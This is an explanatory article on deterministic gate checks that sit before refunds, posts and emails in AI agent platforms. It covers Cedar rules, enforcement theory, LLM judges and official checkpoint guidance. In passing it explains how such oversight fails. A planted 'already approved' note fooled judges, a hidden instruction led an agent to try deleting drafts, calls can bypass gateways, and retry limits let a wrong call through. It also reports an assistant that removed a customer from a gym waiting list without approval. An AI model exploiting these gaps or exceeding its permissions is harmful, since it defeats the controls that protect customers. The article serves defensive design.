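# Deterministic gate checks before publication, spending and personal-data steps in AI agent platforms

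## How an agent platform carries out an action and where a gate check sits

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it take actions. A company gives the agent a goal, such as clearing the day's complaints, and the agent looks up orders, pays refunds and answers customers, often with no person watching each step. Some of these actions are hard or impossible to reverse. Readers may copy a public post before anyone deletes it, and a customer's address stays known to whoever received it. One safeguard is a gate check, which is ordinary code that inspects an action before it happens and allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to review. A gate is deterministic if the same action, checked against the same records and the same version of the rules, always gets the same result.

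### The agent loop

A language model by itself only produces text. To let it do anything else, a developer offers it tools, which are functions in ordinary software that the model can request by name. OpenAI's guide *Function calling* includes issuing a refund for a lost order among its examples. For each tool, the developer supplies a name, a description and a schema, which lists the tool's arguments and their types. The developer keeps the tool's code. Anthropic's *How tool use works* explains that the company's model, Claude, receives only the schema and any result that comes back.

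To use a tool, the model writes a tool call: a structured request that contains the tool's name and its arguments. At this point nothing has happened in the world. Anthropic is blunt about the division of labour: "The model never runs anything on its own." Running things is the job of the platform, the program that surrounds the model, and the two pass control back and forth in a loop:

1. The platform sends the model the goal, the conversation so far and the list of tools.
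2. The model replies with one or more tool calls, and a field in the reply shows that it stopped in order to use a tool.
3. The platform reads the name and arguments out of each call and runs the matching code.
4. The platform sends the output back to the model, labelled with the identifier of the call that it answers.
5. The model either proposes another call, which repeats the cycle, or writes a final answer, which ends it.

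The model proposes an action in step 2, and the platform executes it in step 3. A gate check runs between these steps, when the platform has the complete request but has not yet acted on it.

A single reply can contain several tool calls, and OpenAI advises developers to assume that it will, so a gate has to inspect every call. A developer's own gate cannot check calls to some tools this way. Web search, for example, can run on the model provider's servers, and the search has usually finished before the developer's program receives any record of it. Payments and posts normally run in the developer's own code, where the gate can check them first.

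### A refund without a gate

An online retailer, for example, might use an agent to post announcements, issue refunds, buy advertising and answer customers from their order records. The agent has three tools that affect the outside world. `publish_post` puts text on the retailer's public pages, `pay` sends money to a customer or an advertising seller, and `send_email` sends a message to any address. The agent can also look up orders, which changes nothing.

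A customer writes that the lamp in order 4471 arrived broken and that she paid $600 for it. The order record shows a price of $60. The retailer has a rule that a refund may never exceed what the customer paid, and a manager has written this rule into the agent's instructions. The model nevertheless copies the customer's figure into its request:

```
{ "name": "pay",
  "arguments": { "order_id": "4471",
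                 "payee": "customer",
                 "amount": 600,
                 "reason": "lamp arrived broken" } }
```

The platform hands the request to `pay`. The code behind `pay` confirms that order 4471 exists and that the amount is a positive number. Both checks pass, so $600 leaves the retailer's account. The tool returns "payment complete", the model reads this and writes the customer a note, and the loop ends. An employee who later reads the transcript will find a complaint, a refund and a satisfied customer, and will notice the mistake only by opening the order record.

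### Policy-permissive and self-enforcing tools

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, call a tool policy-permissive if it runs any well-formed call, even one that the organisation's rules forbid. For example, an airline's cancellation tool might check that a reservation exists and then cancel it, even if the fare doesn't allow it. A self-enforcing tool has the rule built in. If a shop's cancellation tool first confirms that the order is still pending and that the reason is valid, a forbidden request returns an error and leaves the order unchanged. The agent can read that error and try something else, whereas a policy-permissive tool would run the same request without returning an error.

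Many tools are strict about one rule and permissive about another. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), which tests customer-service agents on simulated customers, builds some of an airline's and a shop's rules into the tools and leaves others in a policy document. If a payment method is not in the customer's profile, the tool returns "Error: payment not found". The free baggage allowance exists only as text, and the agent itself enters how many bags the passenger must pay for. Similarly, the retailer's `pay` checks that the order exists but is permissive about the amount.

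When the retailer owns the tool's code, writing the missing rule into the tool is often better than adding a gate. Reddy and colleagues make this point, noting that a gate in front of a tool that already enforces the rule only repeats the tool's work. A gate can enforce the retailer's rules when someone else owns the code. For example, a bank or an advertising seller may supply the function that moves the money, and neither has any reason to enforce the retailer's refund rules. A gate can also enforce rules that cover several tools at once, such as a limit on everything the agent spends in a day.

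Developers can also reduce the risk by giving the model fewer values to fill in. OpenAI recommends that if the program already has the order number, the program, not the model, should supply it to the refund tool. The retailer could go further and have the program copy the amount from the order record, which would prevent the $600 request. This works for full refunds. If the customer keeps a scratched lamp and gets part of her money back, somebody has to choose the amount, and when the model chooses it, a check on that amount is useful again.

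### The same refund with a gate

Reddy and colleagues define a gate as a function that takes the tool's name, the arguments, and the current state of the database, and returns either "allow" or "reject". Their gates read records but never change them, and they don't call a language model. Several gates can check one call in sequence, and the first rejection is final.

The retailer's gate for `pay` looks up order 4471, takes the price of $60 and subtracts any refund that the customer has already received, which here is nothing. It then compares the remaining $60 with the requested $600 and rejects the call. The customer's account of what she paid plays no part in the comparison. The platform never runs `pay`, and in place of a payment confirmation the model receives a refusal:

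```
{ "isError": true,
  "text": "Refund refused. The customer paid $60 for order 4471
           and a refund may not exceed that sum. No money moved." }
```

On the next pass through the loop, the model can propose a $60 refund. The gate allows it, `pay` runs as it would without a gate, and the model generates a message to the customer about what to expect.

The refusal comes back through the same channel as an ordinary result. AWS's *Use an AgentCore Gateway with Policy in AgentCore*, part of the documentation for the agent platform of Amazon's cloud business, shows an example of each. Both contain text for the model, but the refusal also has an error flag set to "true", and its text includes "Tool Execution Denied: Tool call not allowed due to policy enforcement". The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools, treats invalid arguments similarly. Model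 Context Protocol's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* argues for returning these errors as tool results so that the model can read the text, correct the arguments and try again. If the platform treated the error as a technical fault in the connection, the model might never see the explanation. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude will typically retry an invalid call two or three times with corrections before apologising to the user.

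The wording of a refusal therefore affects what happens next. The sample refusal from AWS also includes the reason, which is that no policy applies to the request and the system denies such requests by default. This shows that the call failed but not which call would succeed. OpenAI's *Guardrails* has a more helpful example, in which a check for secret keys returns "Remove secrets before calling this tool." The retailer's message likewise includes the limit. The gate guarantees that the $600 payment did not run, but a good message only makes it more likely that the agent will then make the right payment.

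Which errors a gate catches also depends on the facts its rule uses. In the AWS tutorial *Getting started with Policy in AgentCore*, developers build a refund tool and a one-line rule that permits refunds below $1,000. A test call for $500 passes and one for $2,000 fails. This gate is useful, but the rule checks only the amount requested, so it would let the retailer's agent refund $600 for a $60 lamp. To stop that refund, the rule would also have to use the order record.

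### Places to put the gate

The verdict takes effect at what engineers call the enforcement point, which can be inside the agent's own program. For example, OpenAI's toolkit for building agents has "tool guardrails", which a developer attaches to a particular tool and which run on every call to it. Before the tool runs, OpenAI says, a guardrail can allow the call, skip it and return a message, or halt the whole run. Anthropic offers a similar hook, which is developer's code that runs before each tool call and returns a decision with a reason.

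The enforcement point can also be a gateway, a separate service that sits between agents and tools. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a gateway in which software called a policy engine checks each request against written rules before the gateway grants access to a tool. Because the rules are stored outside the agent's code, a retailer with five agents can write the refund rule once, and a programmer who rebuilds an agent cannot drop the rule by accident. The gateway also hides any tool that the rules would never permit. The refund tool stays visible because some refunds are permitted, but AWS points out that a particular call to a visible tool may still be refused.

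A gateway only helps with calls that go through it. If the agent's program holds the bank's password and can contact the bank directly, the gateway cannot block those calls. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a system that pauses tool calls inside the agent's program and sends them to a checking service. The paper acknowledges that this system has the same limit, since it offers no protection against calls that bypass the program. It also argues that most agent software executes tool calls directly, with no general control point beforehand. The features from OpenAI, Anthropic and AWS provide such a point, but a developer still has to attach a rule to it.

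The last place to put the check is in the tool itself, which then enforces its own rule. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* recommends putting the check next to the tool that has the side effect, because input checks run only on the first agent in a chain and output checks run only on the agent that produces the final answer. If the retailer's complaints agent passes a refund to a second agent, and a third writes to the customer, neither kind of check covers the second agent. A check on `pay` would still run when the second agent issues the refund.

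### Prompt rules, text filters and model judges

A rule in the prompt is an instruction that the model reads with the rest of its input. *τ²-Bench* (2025), a successor to τ-bench, gives the agent its policies in the prompt, and nothing outside the model ensures that the agent follows them on a given call. An agent in τ-bench can submit a return without the customer's explicit agreement, which Yao and colleagues count as a breach of the policy.

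A filter on final text checks what the agent writes at the end of its work, after any payments have been made. It also misses the text of a public post, which the agent passes as an argument to `publish_post` and not in its final answer. Filters on incoming messages can also act too late. In one version of OpenAI's toolkit, they run alongside the model by default, and OpenAI cautions that tools may already have run by the time a filter flags a message.

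A model judge is a second language model or a trained classifier that assesses whether a call is acceptable. It can run at the same point as a gate and handle questions that fixed code cannot, but its verdicts can be wrong and may vary between runs.

### Four severities

A check that fails does not have to stop the action. The severity of the check determines what follows:

- Block: the platform refuses the call, and the call does not run.
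- Hold: the call waits until an authorised person releases or refuses it.
- Advisory warning: a message reports the broken rule, while the call goes ahead or may go ahead.
- Log entry: the platform records the failure and stops nothing.

Products use different names for these outcomes. Yuan and colleagues call them "block" and "pending", and Anthropic's hook can return "deny" or "ask". The retailer would block the $600 refund for the lamp, since no employee ought to approve it. A $900 refund on a $900 sofa breaks no such rule, but the retailer might still hold it until someone looks at the photographs.

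## What makes a check deterministic, and which rules it can decide

The retailer's gate blocked the $600 refund after a subtraction and a comparison. The check is deterministic because anyone who repeats these steps with the same record gets the same answer. That is all "deterministic" means, so a deterministic gate can still apply a badly written rule. Some rules also depend on questions that fixed code cannot answer.

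### What has to stay the same

Reddy and colleagues do not let their gates write to the database or call a language model. Both restrictions help a check give the same result each time it runs. A check that changed the records might give a different result on a second run, and calling a model introduces chance. Setting a model's "temperature" to zero makes it pick the most likely next word each time, but in practice this does not make an agent repeatable. When Reddy and colleagues ran both their agent and their simulated customer at zero, the same task could still succeed in one trial and fail in another.

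Even without a model, a verdict repeats only if everything that goes into it is the same:

- Structured arguments. The amount has to arrive as a number in its own field. If the model wrote "about sixty dollars, plus postage", some program would have to interpret the phrase, and that interpretation would become part of the check.
- Trusted state. The price has to come from the order record, which the customer cannot edit. A gate that took the price from the conversation would be just as repeatable, but customers could then choose the verdict by choosing what to write.
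- A trusted clock. A rule such as "refunds within 30 days of delivery" gives different answers on day 30 and day 31. The time is therefore an input like any other, and it should come from the platform's clock and not from a date that the model fills in.
- The policy version. If a manager raises a limit at noon, the gate may refuse a call at 11:59 and allow the same call at 12:01.
- The order of evaluation. Where several gates check a call in turn and one rejection is enough, the order does not affect whether the call runs. It does affect which reason the model receives, and so what the model is likely to try next.

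A deterministic check can give different verdicts on identical requests if its other inputs have changed. The gate allows a $60 refund for the lamp and refuses the same request an hour later because the customer has already been refunded. To show an auditor that both verdicts were right, the retailer has to log what the gate read each time: the arguments, the amount still refundable, the time and the policy version.

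### How Cedar combines rules

Developers can write such checks in an ordinary programming language, as Reddy and colleagues did in Python, or in a language made for rules, such as AWS's open-source Cedar. In March 2026, AWS announced in *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* that customers could store Cedar policies in its policy engine.

A Cedar policy has an effect, a scope and a condition. The effect is `permit` or `forbid`. The scope identifies who is asking, which tool they want to use and through which gateway. The condition follows the word `when` or `unless`, and it can use the tool's arguments and the labels in the caller's login token. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives the example of a refund tool that only a user called John may operate. In shortened form, the policy is:

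```
permit (principal, action == process_refund, resource == refund_gateway)
when   { username == "John" && amount < 500 };
```

A company may have dozens of policies, and several can match the same request. The engine combines them as follows:

1. If any `forbid` policy matches, the engine denies the request.
2. If no `forbid` policy matches and at least one `permit` policy does, the engine allows it.
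3. If no policy matches at all, the engine denies it. This is called default deny.

Each policy checks only the request, not other policies, so a company can list its policies in any order and get the same verdict.

Suppose the retailer keeps John's `permit` policy and adds a second one that forbids refunds unless the payee is the customer. If John requests $200 for the customer, the `forbid` does not apply, the `permit` matches and the refund goes through. If he requests $200 for an advertising seller, the `forbid` overrides the `permit`. A $900 request for the customer also fails. Meeting the `unless` condition only exempts it from the `forbid`. It still needs a matching `permit`, and $900 is over that policy's limit.

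According to AWS, the only context available to policies in this system is the arguments that the tool receives, so a policy cannot look up order 4471 to find out what the lamp cost. This limit also makes verdicts easy to reproduce, because a log of the request contains nearly everything that went into the decision. The retailer could add the price as an extra argument, but if the model fills it in, the gate will only compare one of the model's figures with another. Either the agent's program has to copy the price from the order record, or the refund tool has to make the comparison itself.

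### Why a $500 refund fails

The refund example in AWS's documentation also shows how a deterministic gate can be wrong. The plain-English requirements above the code include "Refunds are limited to $500 or less", but the code permits a refund when `amount < 500`. A request for exactly $500 meets the English requirement and fails the condition in the code. No `permit` policy matches, so default deny blocks John's $500 refund every time he tries.

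The page contains both readings, since the explanation below the code describes the limit as "less than $500". AWS also uses this stricter wording in its instructions for writing policies in natural language and in a guide on GitHub. The code matches this wording and conflicts only with the list of requirements. The policy engine can't determine which limit the company wanted, because it only has the symbol `<`. If the company meant "$500 or less", someone has to change the symbol to `<=`.

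This kind of mistake is easy to find and fix in a deterministic gate. One test call for exactly $500 exposes it, and once someone corrects the symbol, the same call will always pass. Until then, the gate refuses every $500 refund that customers are owed. The opposite mistake, using `<=` in place of `<`, would be worse for the retailer because the gate would allow every $500 refund the company meant to stop. Units can cause similar trouble. If the refund tool counts in cents, `amount < 500` blocks every refund of $5 or more.

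AWS can also convert a rule from English into Cedar automatically, and it warns customers that "Policies must be clear and unambiguous." The engine would apply a badly converted policy as consistently as a good one. But the conversion happens before the policy takes effect, so someone can first read the result and test it with a few requests near the limit.

### Rules that no gate can enforce

A gate cannot enforce some rules even if it is programmed correctly. In the July preprint *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which rules a gate can enforce when actions cannot be undone.

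Ray treats the agent's work as a sequence of actions with data attached, such as a payment of $60 to a customer. A rule specifies which sequences are acceptable. Before each action runs, the gate must decide immediately, based on the proposed action and what has happened so far. A good gate is both sound and transparent. It is sound if the actions that run never break the rule, whatever the agent proposes. It is transparent if it never blocks or alters the actions of an agent that follows the rule. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a gate that blocks everything is sound and a gate that allows everything is transparent.

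The theorem is that a deterministic gate can have both properties only if the rule is a "safety property", which means that every breach of the rule shows at some finite point and nothing that happens later can repair it. "Never refund more than the customer paid" is a safety property, because the breach is complete as soon as the $600 leaves the account. The values and counters that the gate stores must also be enough to determine whether the sequence so far is still acceptable.

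The proof has two halves. If a rule meets these conditions, the gate can track the sequence of actions and refuse exactly the ones that would complete a breach, so it never refuses an agent that obeys the rule. If a rule isn't a safety property, some endless sequence of actions breaks it even though the agent could still have complied after every step. A transparent gate has to allow each of these steps, because each could belong to an acceptable sequence. It therefore allows the whole sequence, and the agent breaks the rule.

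Ray's example is the rule "every pay is eventually followed by a confirm". Suppose the retailer wants the agent to eventually confirm each refund to the customer, and the agent proposes a refund. If the gate allows it, the agent may never send the confirmation, but no one can ever say the rule has been broken, because the message might still come later. If the gate blocks the refund, it may stop an agent that would have sent the confirmation.

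Adding a deadline does not solve this. If the confirmation has to follow within an hour, a breach can be detected at a definite time, but the gate has no call to refuse at that time because the breach consists of a missing call. Ray credits Basin and colleagues (2013) with the distinction between actions that a monitor can control and events that it can only observe, and the passing of an hour is an event that it can only observe.

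The retailer can get fairly close with a different rule, under which a gate blocks any new refund while an earlier one lacks its confirmation. The last refund of the day might still go unconfirmed, so the retailer would also need a scheduled job to look for such cases.

Ray traces the classical result to Schneider (2000), who showed that monitors watching a running program can enforce only safety properties. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) then described a more powerful monitor, which can hold an action back and reinsert it later. It could queue the payment until the confirmation appears, then release both in order. This is awkward for a refund, since the agent would have to confirm a payment that hasn't happened yet. Ray adapts the older theory to agents, whose actions can be irreversible and can carry any data. Ray also finds that letting a gate rewrite calls doesn't let it enforce any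 more rules. It could cut the $600 refund to $60 and save the agent a second attempt, but it could already enforce the refund limit by blocking the call.

The theorem assumes that the facts the gate reads are correct, and it does not account for side effects of a refusal, such as delays. Within these limits, the guarantee is strong because it covers every possible sequence of proposals. For example, if someone tricks an agent into asking for $600 fifty times, the gate refuses every request.

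### A transfer cap, a revocation and a ban on leaking personal data

Ray's paper describes an assistant that sends email and moves money for its user under three policies. It may not transfer more than a set amount to any one recipient in a day. It may not send anything after the user revokes its access. It may never email personal data to anyone not on an approved list.

All three are safety properties, but they need different kinds of facts. For the transfer cap, the gate keeps a running total for each recipient and day, adds the proposed amount and compares the sum with the cap. For the revocation rule, it only has to store whether the user has revoked access. Neither rule requires understanding language. Reddy and colleagues call rules like these "state-decidable", meaning that code can decide them from the call's arguments and the current records. Their airline gates include two more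 examples, which block any change to the number of passengers on a booking and any change to a record that the agent has not yet read in the current session.

Code can decide only part of the ban on leaking personal data. It can check whether the recipient is on the approved list, but whether an email contains personal data depends on the email's meaning. Pattern-matching software can catch many items with a recognisable form, such as email addresses. But a sentence like "the lady above the bakery whose lamp arrived broken" may identify a customer just as well, and it has no pattern to match. Ray therefore assumes that the gate has to rely on a judge that sometimes makes mistakes.

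The retailer can avoid the question by choosing a stricter rule, under which the agent may not email unapproved recipients at all. Code can decide whether an email follows that rule, and no personal data will reach a stranger by email. But the agent also can't email a new customer to say what time the shop opens.

Even if code can decide each call, it may be impossible to check a set of rules in advance. Ray considers whether a company can find out, before it switches a rule on, if that rule can ever fire. A program can always answer this if the rules use counters that only go up and compare them with fixed numbers, though the computation may take a long time. Spending caps, quotas and revocation rules can all have this form. But if the rule language allows two counters that can go down as well as up and that rules can test for zero, no program can answer the question for every set of rules.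 The gate can still decide each call as it arrives, but the company can't always identify a rule that can never fire before switching it on.

### Misses and false blocks

A judge usually produces a score, and the platform blocks the call if the score reaches a threshold. For example, imagine that a judge gives eight outgoing emails a score between 0 and 1 for how likely they are to contain personal data. Four of them really do, and they score 0.95, 0.90, 0.55 and 0.40. The four harmless ones score 0.60, 0.45, 0.20 and 0.10. The retailer can set the threshold wherever it likes:

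| Block at or above | Misses | False blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| 0.50 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 0.30 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

No threshold avoids both misses and false blocks, because one harmless email scores higher than two of the emails with personal data. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but adds false blocks.

Ray uses the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result from statistics, to show that this trade-off has a limit. For any given information about a call and any tolerated rate of misses, there is a lowest achievable rate of false blocks. No combination of judges can beat it if they all work from the same information. A particular judge may be well short of this limit, in which case a better model can help. Once a judge reaches the limit, only better information can reduce false blocks without allowing more misses. For instance, the retailer could give the judge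 the customer's record, so that it can check whether an address in an email belongs to the person receiving it. If harmless emails can only receive scores that forbidden emails might also receive, a gate with no misses has to block everything.

Error rates from a fixed set of examples can also be misleading, because a refusal changes what the agent does next. Ray describes two systems whose judges have the same error rates and whose agents behave the same way when nothing is blocked. After a block, one agent stops and the other proposes a new violation. The company could not tell these systems apart without running them with the gate in place.

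A judge is also vulnerable because a stranger may have written some of the text it reads. Ray inserted a short note claiming that an administrator had already approved the action, and most of the judges in that test then missed more violations. A gate that compares $600 with $60 doesn't read such a note, so the note can't affect its decision.

### Google's semantic governance policies

Google has built a product that uses a language model to check every tool call an agent proposes against plain-English rules called semantic governance policies. The model reads the rules together with the user's request, the conversation so far, the list of tools and the call itself, then returns "ALLOW" or "DENY" with a reason. Unlike AWS's English rules, these never become code, and Google notes that the policy is "not translated to a special-purpose policy language".

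The judge checks the call against both the company's rules and the user's request, and the call has to pass both checks. If someone asks for a summary of their calendar and the agent tries to send an email, the judge should reject the call, even if no rule mentions email.

Help Net Security's *Google’s semantic governance policies can block an AI agent’s tool call* reports an example from Google about a finance team. The team's agent can search a shared drive, read files, send email and delete drafts. Its single policy is that before the earnings release, unreleased quarterly results may go only to addresses at example.com, however urgent the request is and however senior the person making it. Google describes three calls:

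- The agent emails the results to the company's controller, and the judge allows it.
- The agent emails an outside investor and copies in a personal Gmail account. The judge denies this under the policy.
- The agent reads a planning document in which someone has hidden an instruction to delete the drafts in a folder called Forecasts. It tries to delete them, and the judge denies this because the user never asked for it.

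The policy in this example resembles Ray's rule about personal data, and the judge makes decisions here that a simple gate can't. Code could check the recipient's address and the date, but deciding whether an attachment contains unreleased results requires judging its content. The deletion is harder still for fixed code, because the arguments of a delete command don't show whether the idea came from the user or from a document. A Cedar policy could forbid all deletions, but then the agent could not delete a draft when the user wanted it gone.

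When an LLM acts as the judge, the verdict is no longer deterministic. Deepti Sehrawat, a software engineer at Google, wrote, "Because verdicts come from an LLM, which is probabilistic, they may vary." Sehrawat advises companies to begin in "dry run" mode, which logs verdicts without enforcing them, and to keep their other controls. The judge also doesn't evaluate replies that the model streams piece by piece.

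The judge bases its decisions on the conversation, the agent's instructions and the policies, so Google tells customers to write facts such as the earnings date into the instructions. If the company postpones its earnings release by a week and nobody edits the instructions, the judge will use the wrong date. A gate that reads the date from trusted state, such as the company's own calendar, would avoid this as long as someone keeps the calendar up to date.

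Some of Google's other examples don't need a judge. One rule in Google Cloud's documentation refuses automated refunds above $75, and another accepts only refunds of $80 or less. Both rules just compare two numbers. Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* shows a sample log entry in which the judge used 1,859 tokens, the small units of text that models process, to approve one refund. The only constraint given in the judge's reason is on the length of the order ID, which a line of code could measure exactly.

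These policies are convenient because a compliance officer can write or change a rule without a programmer, but mistakes are harder to correct. If a verdict is unexpected, Google recommends reading the judge's reason, adjusting the wording and trying again in dry run mode. One good result after such a change is weaker evidence that the rule works than it would be with `amount <= 500`, because the next verdict on the same call could differ. Google presents these policies as an addition to older controls, and its table of controls assigns employees' approval limits to ordinary access rules.

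### Sapien: a model writes the rules and code enforces them

The retailer's agent has a narrow job, so its managers can write the rules in advance. This is difficult for a general assistant, because the same payment may be right if the user asked for a refund to a friend but theft if the user asked for a summary of the inbox. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, present a system from Google and the University of Massachusetts Amherst in which a model writes a new policy for each task and ordinary code then enforces it.

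The model that writes the policy runs before the agent starts and reads only the user's request and the tools' documentation. Its input includes no emails or web pages, so instructions an attacker hides in them can't influence the rules. The model drafts a policy, then a second call to the same model reviews the draft against a checklist and corrects it.

The result is a pattern of permitted calls. For example, `read_inbox . send_email` means the agent must read the inbox before it can send an email. Small Python functions can add conditions on the arguments. If the user writes "Pay my Acme invoice", the policy requires the agent to fetch the list of invoices first, then lets it pay only Acme and only the amount on the invoice. The enforcement code records each call and its result, tracks how far the agent has got in the pattern, and refuses any call that does not continue it.

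Enforcement is deterministic wherever the conditions are plain code, so the same policy, earlier results and proposed call always produce the same verdict. Writing the policy is not deterministic, because a model does it and might produce a different policy for the same request on another day. A policy can also be wrong in the same way as AWS's $500 example. Tiffany and colleagues mention a condition that requires the name "London Luxury Hotel", as in the user's request, when the database has "London Luxury". The code would then refuse the correct hotel. Nobody reads these policies before they take effect, whereas a company that uses Cedar can inspect each one.

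Sometimes a model has to add to the policy during the task. If the user says "Do the tasks on my TODO list" and gives its web address, the initial policy can permit only a visit to that page. The model writes the rest once the agent has fetched the list. This exposes the model to text from a web page, but Tiffany and colleagues argue that the user has chosen to treat that page as part of the request. Anyone who can edit the list could simply add a malicious task to it.

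Sapien can also use a judge for questions of meaning, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The judge receives only the two texts and returns yes or no. Its answer can narrow what the policy permits but never widen it. Suppose the user wants a summary of some notes sent to Alice, and hidden text in the notes causes the judge to approve a bad summary. The agent can then send that summary to Alice, but it cannot send anything to anyone else, because the recipient is fixed in code. The retailer could limit the damage from a judge's mistakes in the same way, by running the judge only on emails that have already passed the recipient check.

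Sapien has the limit one would expect from Ray's theorem. If hidden text causes the agent to stop working, the agent makes no forbidden call, so the code has nothing to refuse.

### JevAct: code applies a threshold to a model's score

*Think Before You Act* (2026) combines code and a judge in a single check, which it calls a decision gate. Its system, JevAct, uses a language model to process a company's written policy before the agent goes into use. For each tool that changes data, the model turns the policy into a Python function, a list of yes/no questions, and a logical rule that combines the answers.

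When the agent proposes a change, the function checks everything it can decide from the tool records, such as dates, amounts and counts. A separate model called Kev handles questions about the conversation, such as whether the customer asked for the change. Kev returns only a probability for each possible answer. The platform treats an answer as "no" if the probability of "yes" is 0.05 or lower, and otherwise as "yes". It rejects the call if the function finds a violation or the answers fail the logical rule.

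This threshold favours the agent. Suppose the question is whether a customer agreed to take store credit instead of cash, and Kev puts the probability of "yes" at 0.10. Although "no" is more likely, 0.10 is above the threshold, so the platform counts the answer as "yes" and the call can go ahead. The designers accept some missed violations to avoid blocking valid calls. They also discard any question that too often produces a confident violation on the calls they use for development.

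The Python function, the comparison with 0.05 and the logical rule are all deterministic once they exist, but the probability comes from a model. Kev generates no text, so it avoids the randomness of choosing words, but its probabilities may be wrong, according to the paper. Making the score perfectly repeatable would not fix this, because the gate would make the same mistake each time.

JevAct also gives the agent only two chances to revise a rejected call, then runs the next proposal without a check. This prevents a mistaken judge from blocking the agent forever. But if the retailer's agent kept asking for the $600 refund, the platform would discard the request twice and pay it the third time, even though the code had already found it wrong by subtraction. The retailer could improve on this by keeping the exception for rejections based on Kev's output and removing it for violations that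 the code has established.

AWS customers can build a similar mixture in Cedar. Classmethod's *I tried incorporating Bedrock Guardrails into AgentCore Policy's Cedar policies* shows a policy that forbids a call if a content filter's confidence that the prompt is violent exceeds 0.2. Cedar makes the comparison exactly, but the filter's score can be wrong, so this policy can misjudge a call in a way that `amount < 500` cannot. Google keeps classifiers and fixed rules more separate in its assistant Gemini. According to Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works*, classifiers scan web pages and emails for hidden instructions, and fixed rules outside the model restrict which web addresses Gemini can open or send information to. Google uses the fixed rules because "no detector catches every injection attempt".

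## Why the check comes directly before an irreversible step

Somebody has to write the rule for each gate, test it near its limit and update it when the business changes, and a rule can stop a call that should have gone ahead. An agent handling one complaint might make ten tool calls, most of which only look things up, so a company has to choose which calls to check. Companies usually put a gate directly before any call whose effects they may be unable to reverse.

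### Four questions about undoing an action

Few actions are simply reversible or irreversible. A company can compare them by asking whether it can undo the action, who holds the copies or the money afterwards, how long undoing takes and what it costs. For the retailer, the answers would typically be:

| Action | Can the retailer undo it? | Who holds the copies or money? | How long does undoing take? | What does it cost? |
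|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saving a draft | Yes | The retailer | Seconds | Almost nothing |
| Publishing a post | Only its own copy | Readers, search engines and archives | Seconds for the original, perhaps never for the copies | A correction and some lost trust |
| Card charge | Often, by refund or dispute | The seller | Days to months | Staff time, and the full sum if the dispute fails |
| Final transfer | Only if the recipient pays it back, willingly or by court order | The recipient | No fixed time | Up to the full sum, plus legal fees |
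| Disclosing personal data | No | Whoever received it | Never | Harm to the customer, which money may not repair |

Whether a step can be undone depends mostly on who holds the result. A draft stays on the retailer's own server, so the retailer can delete it without asking anyone. Once money has reached somebody else, the retailer needs that person's cooperation or an outside authority to get it back. If a customer's address has been emailed to someone, even full cooperation may not undo the disclosure, because the recipient can delete the email and still remember the address.

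The answers also depend on how the agent carries out the step. Until late April 2026, customers of the cloud company Railway who deleted a storage volume on its website had 48 hours to reverse the deletion, but deletion through Railway's API, the interface that other software uses, was immediate. In a thread on Railway's forum, *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a customer asked for data that had disappeared on 13 April, and an employee replied that deletion through the API was permanent. A company therefore has to answer the four questions for the exact call that its agent makes.

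### Why monitoring afterwards comes too late

Many companies record what their agents do and raise an alarm when something looks wrong. The alarm prevents a loss only if someone can respond before the action becomes permanent. An employee who finds a bad draft days later can still delete it before it does any harm.

The other four actions in the table leave less time or none. If the agent sends $600 by final transfer, an alarm five minutes later is too late to stop it. By then, a wrong post may have reached a thousand followers, and a customer's address may have reached a stranger. The retailer has longer to respond to a card charge, but the seller has the money during the dispute. In all four cases, the alarm can prompt an attempt at repair, whereas a gate could have stopped the call.

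Monitoring does not recover the first $600, but it is still useful because it can stop the mistake from recurring. If the agent has started to refund ten times the right amount, an alarm after the first refund could prevent the next fifty. People who read logs can also discover problems that no rule covers.

A check made much earlier may lack the details needed to verify the action. Suppose a manager approves an agent's plan to "refund the customer for the broken lamp" at the start of the task. The plan doesn't yet include an amount to check. The amount, the payee and the order number appear together only in the tool call, so a gate directly before execution is the first check that can compare all of them with the records. It also reads the most recent version of those records.

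### The cost of checking every step

If the retailer's agent handled 300 complaints a day with ten tool calls each, a person spending 30 seconds on every call would need 25 hours to review a day's work. Reviewing only the 300 refunds would take two and a half hours. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) from IMDA, Singapore's regulator for digital technology, also concludes that continuous human oversight of everything agents do becomes impractical at scale.

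Ordinary code is much faster, so false blocks are a bigger obstacle than time to checking every call automatically, because they add up over a task. If each check wrongly stops one call in 100 and the errors are independent, a task with one checked call has a 1% chance of a false block, and a task with ten has a chance of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or almost 10%. Nine of those ten checks would guard lookups and drafts, where a mistake does little harm, so the retailer would interrupt many more customers' cases for a small gain in safety.

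### Official guidance on checkpoints

IMDA lists the reversibility of an agent's actions among the factors that determine its risk. It recommends that organisations define checkpoints where a person must approve the next step, such as before "high-stakes or irreversible actions". In one working arrangement it describes, the agent works alone except at critical steps, such as deleting a database or making a payment above a set amount.

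The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) takes a similar position. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced the guide on 1 May together with the US National Security Agency and one agency each from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the agencies ask for human approval "where the cost of error is high", such as before an agent resets a system or deletes critical records. Mondaq's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems* adds that organisations should begin with low-risk tasks and give agents more autonomy only as their security controls mature. The agencies want organisations to put reversibility ahead of efficiency until the methods for testing agents improve.

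These documents are recommendations, and they mostly concern approval by people. Code is still needed to enforce that approval, because an agent that is only instructed to ask first may not ask. For example, the code must detect that a proposed payment exceeds the set amount and block it until the manager answers.

A list of checkpoints can also leave out actions that look harmless. Few companies would think of a waiting list as critical, for example. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an Australian case in which an AI assistant, trying to book gym classes for its user, changed the booking system without approval and removed another customer from a waiting list. It could not reverse the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded by advising people to review and approve what their agents do, and to use them only for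 low-risk tasks.

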